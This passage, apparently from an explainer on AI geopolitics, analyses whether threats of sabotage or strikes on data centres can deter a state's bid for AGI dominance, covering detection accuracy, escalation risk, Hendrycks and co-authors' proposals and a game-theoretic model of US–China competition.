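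Under the compliance condition, poor detection weakens the threat. Suppose a state attacks whenever its intelligence agencies report a bid for dominance. Then p is the share of real bids they detect, and q is the share of ordinary projects they mistake for bids. If they detect 70 percent of real bids but mistake 30 percent of ordinary projects for bids, p − q is 0.4. If they report real bids and ordinary projects at the same rate, p − q is zero, and the threat gives the leader no reason to hold back, however destructive the attack would be.

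Supporters can reply that a serious bid for dominance would be hard to hide as long as it needed enormous computing power. Barnett points out that a government might also struggle to recruit the few leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. CNAS recommends that the United States develop better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models. These measures would help most while AI development depends on large sites and human experts, and less if AI could do the research itself.

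The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Iran attacked data centres in small neighbouring states during a war that had already started. The most important American and Chinese data centres are in nuclear-armed states, and bombing one in peacetime could start a war between nuclear powers. A hidden cyberattack would be less provocative, but the developer might repair the damage in weeks or blame the wrong country.

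Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states start with spying and covert sabotage and use bombs only as a last resort. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The risk of nuclear war could make the threat of such an attack persuasive, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship. But the state making the threat would run that risk to stop a project whose danger it could not be sure of.

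Sabotage may also become routine instead of remaining a threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players in a game. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the basic version each country does better by sabotaging the other. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Root finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition even less stable. Cooperation becomes more attractive when the model includes dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which could harm both countries no matter which built the AI first.
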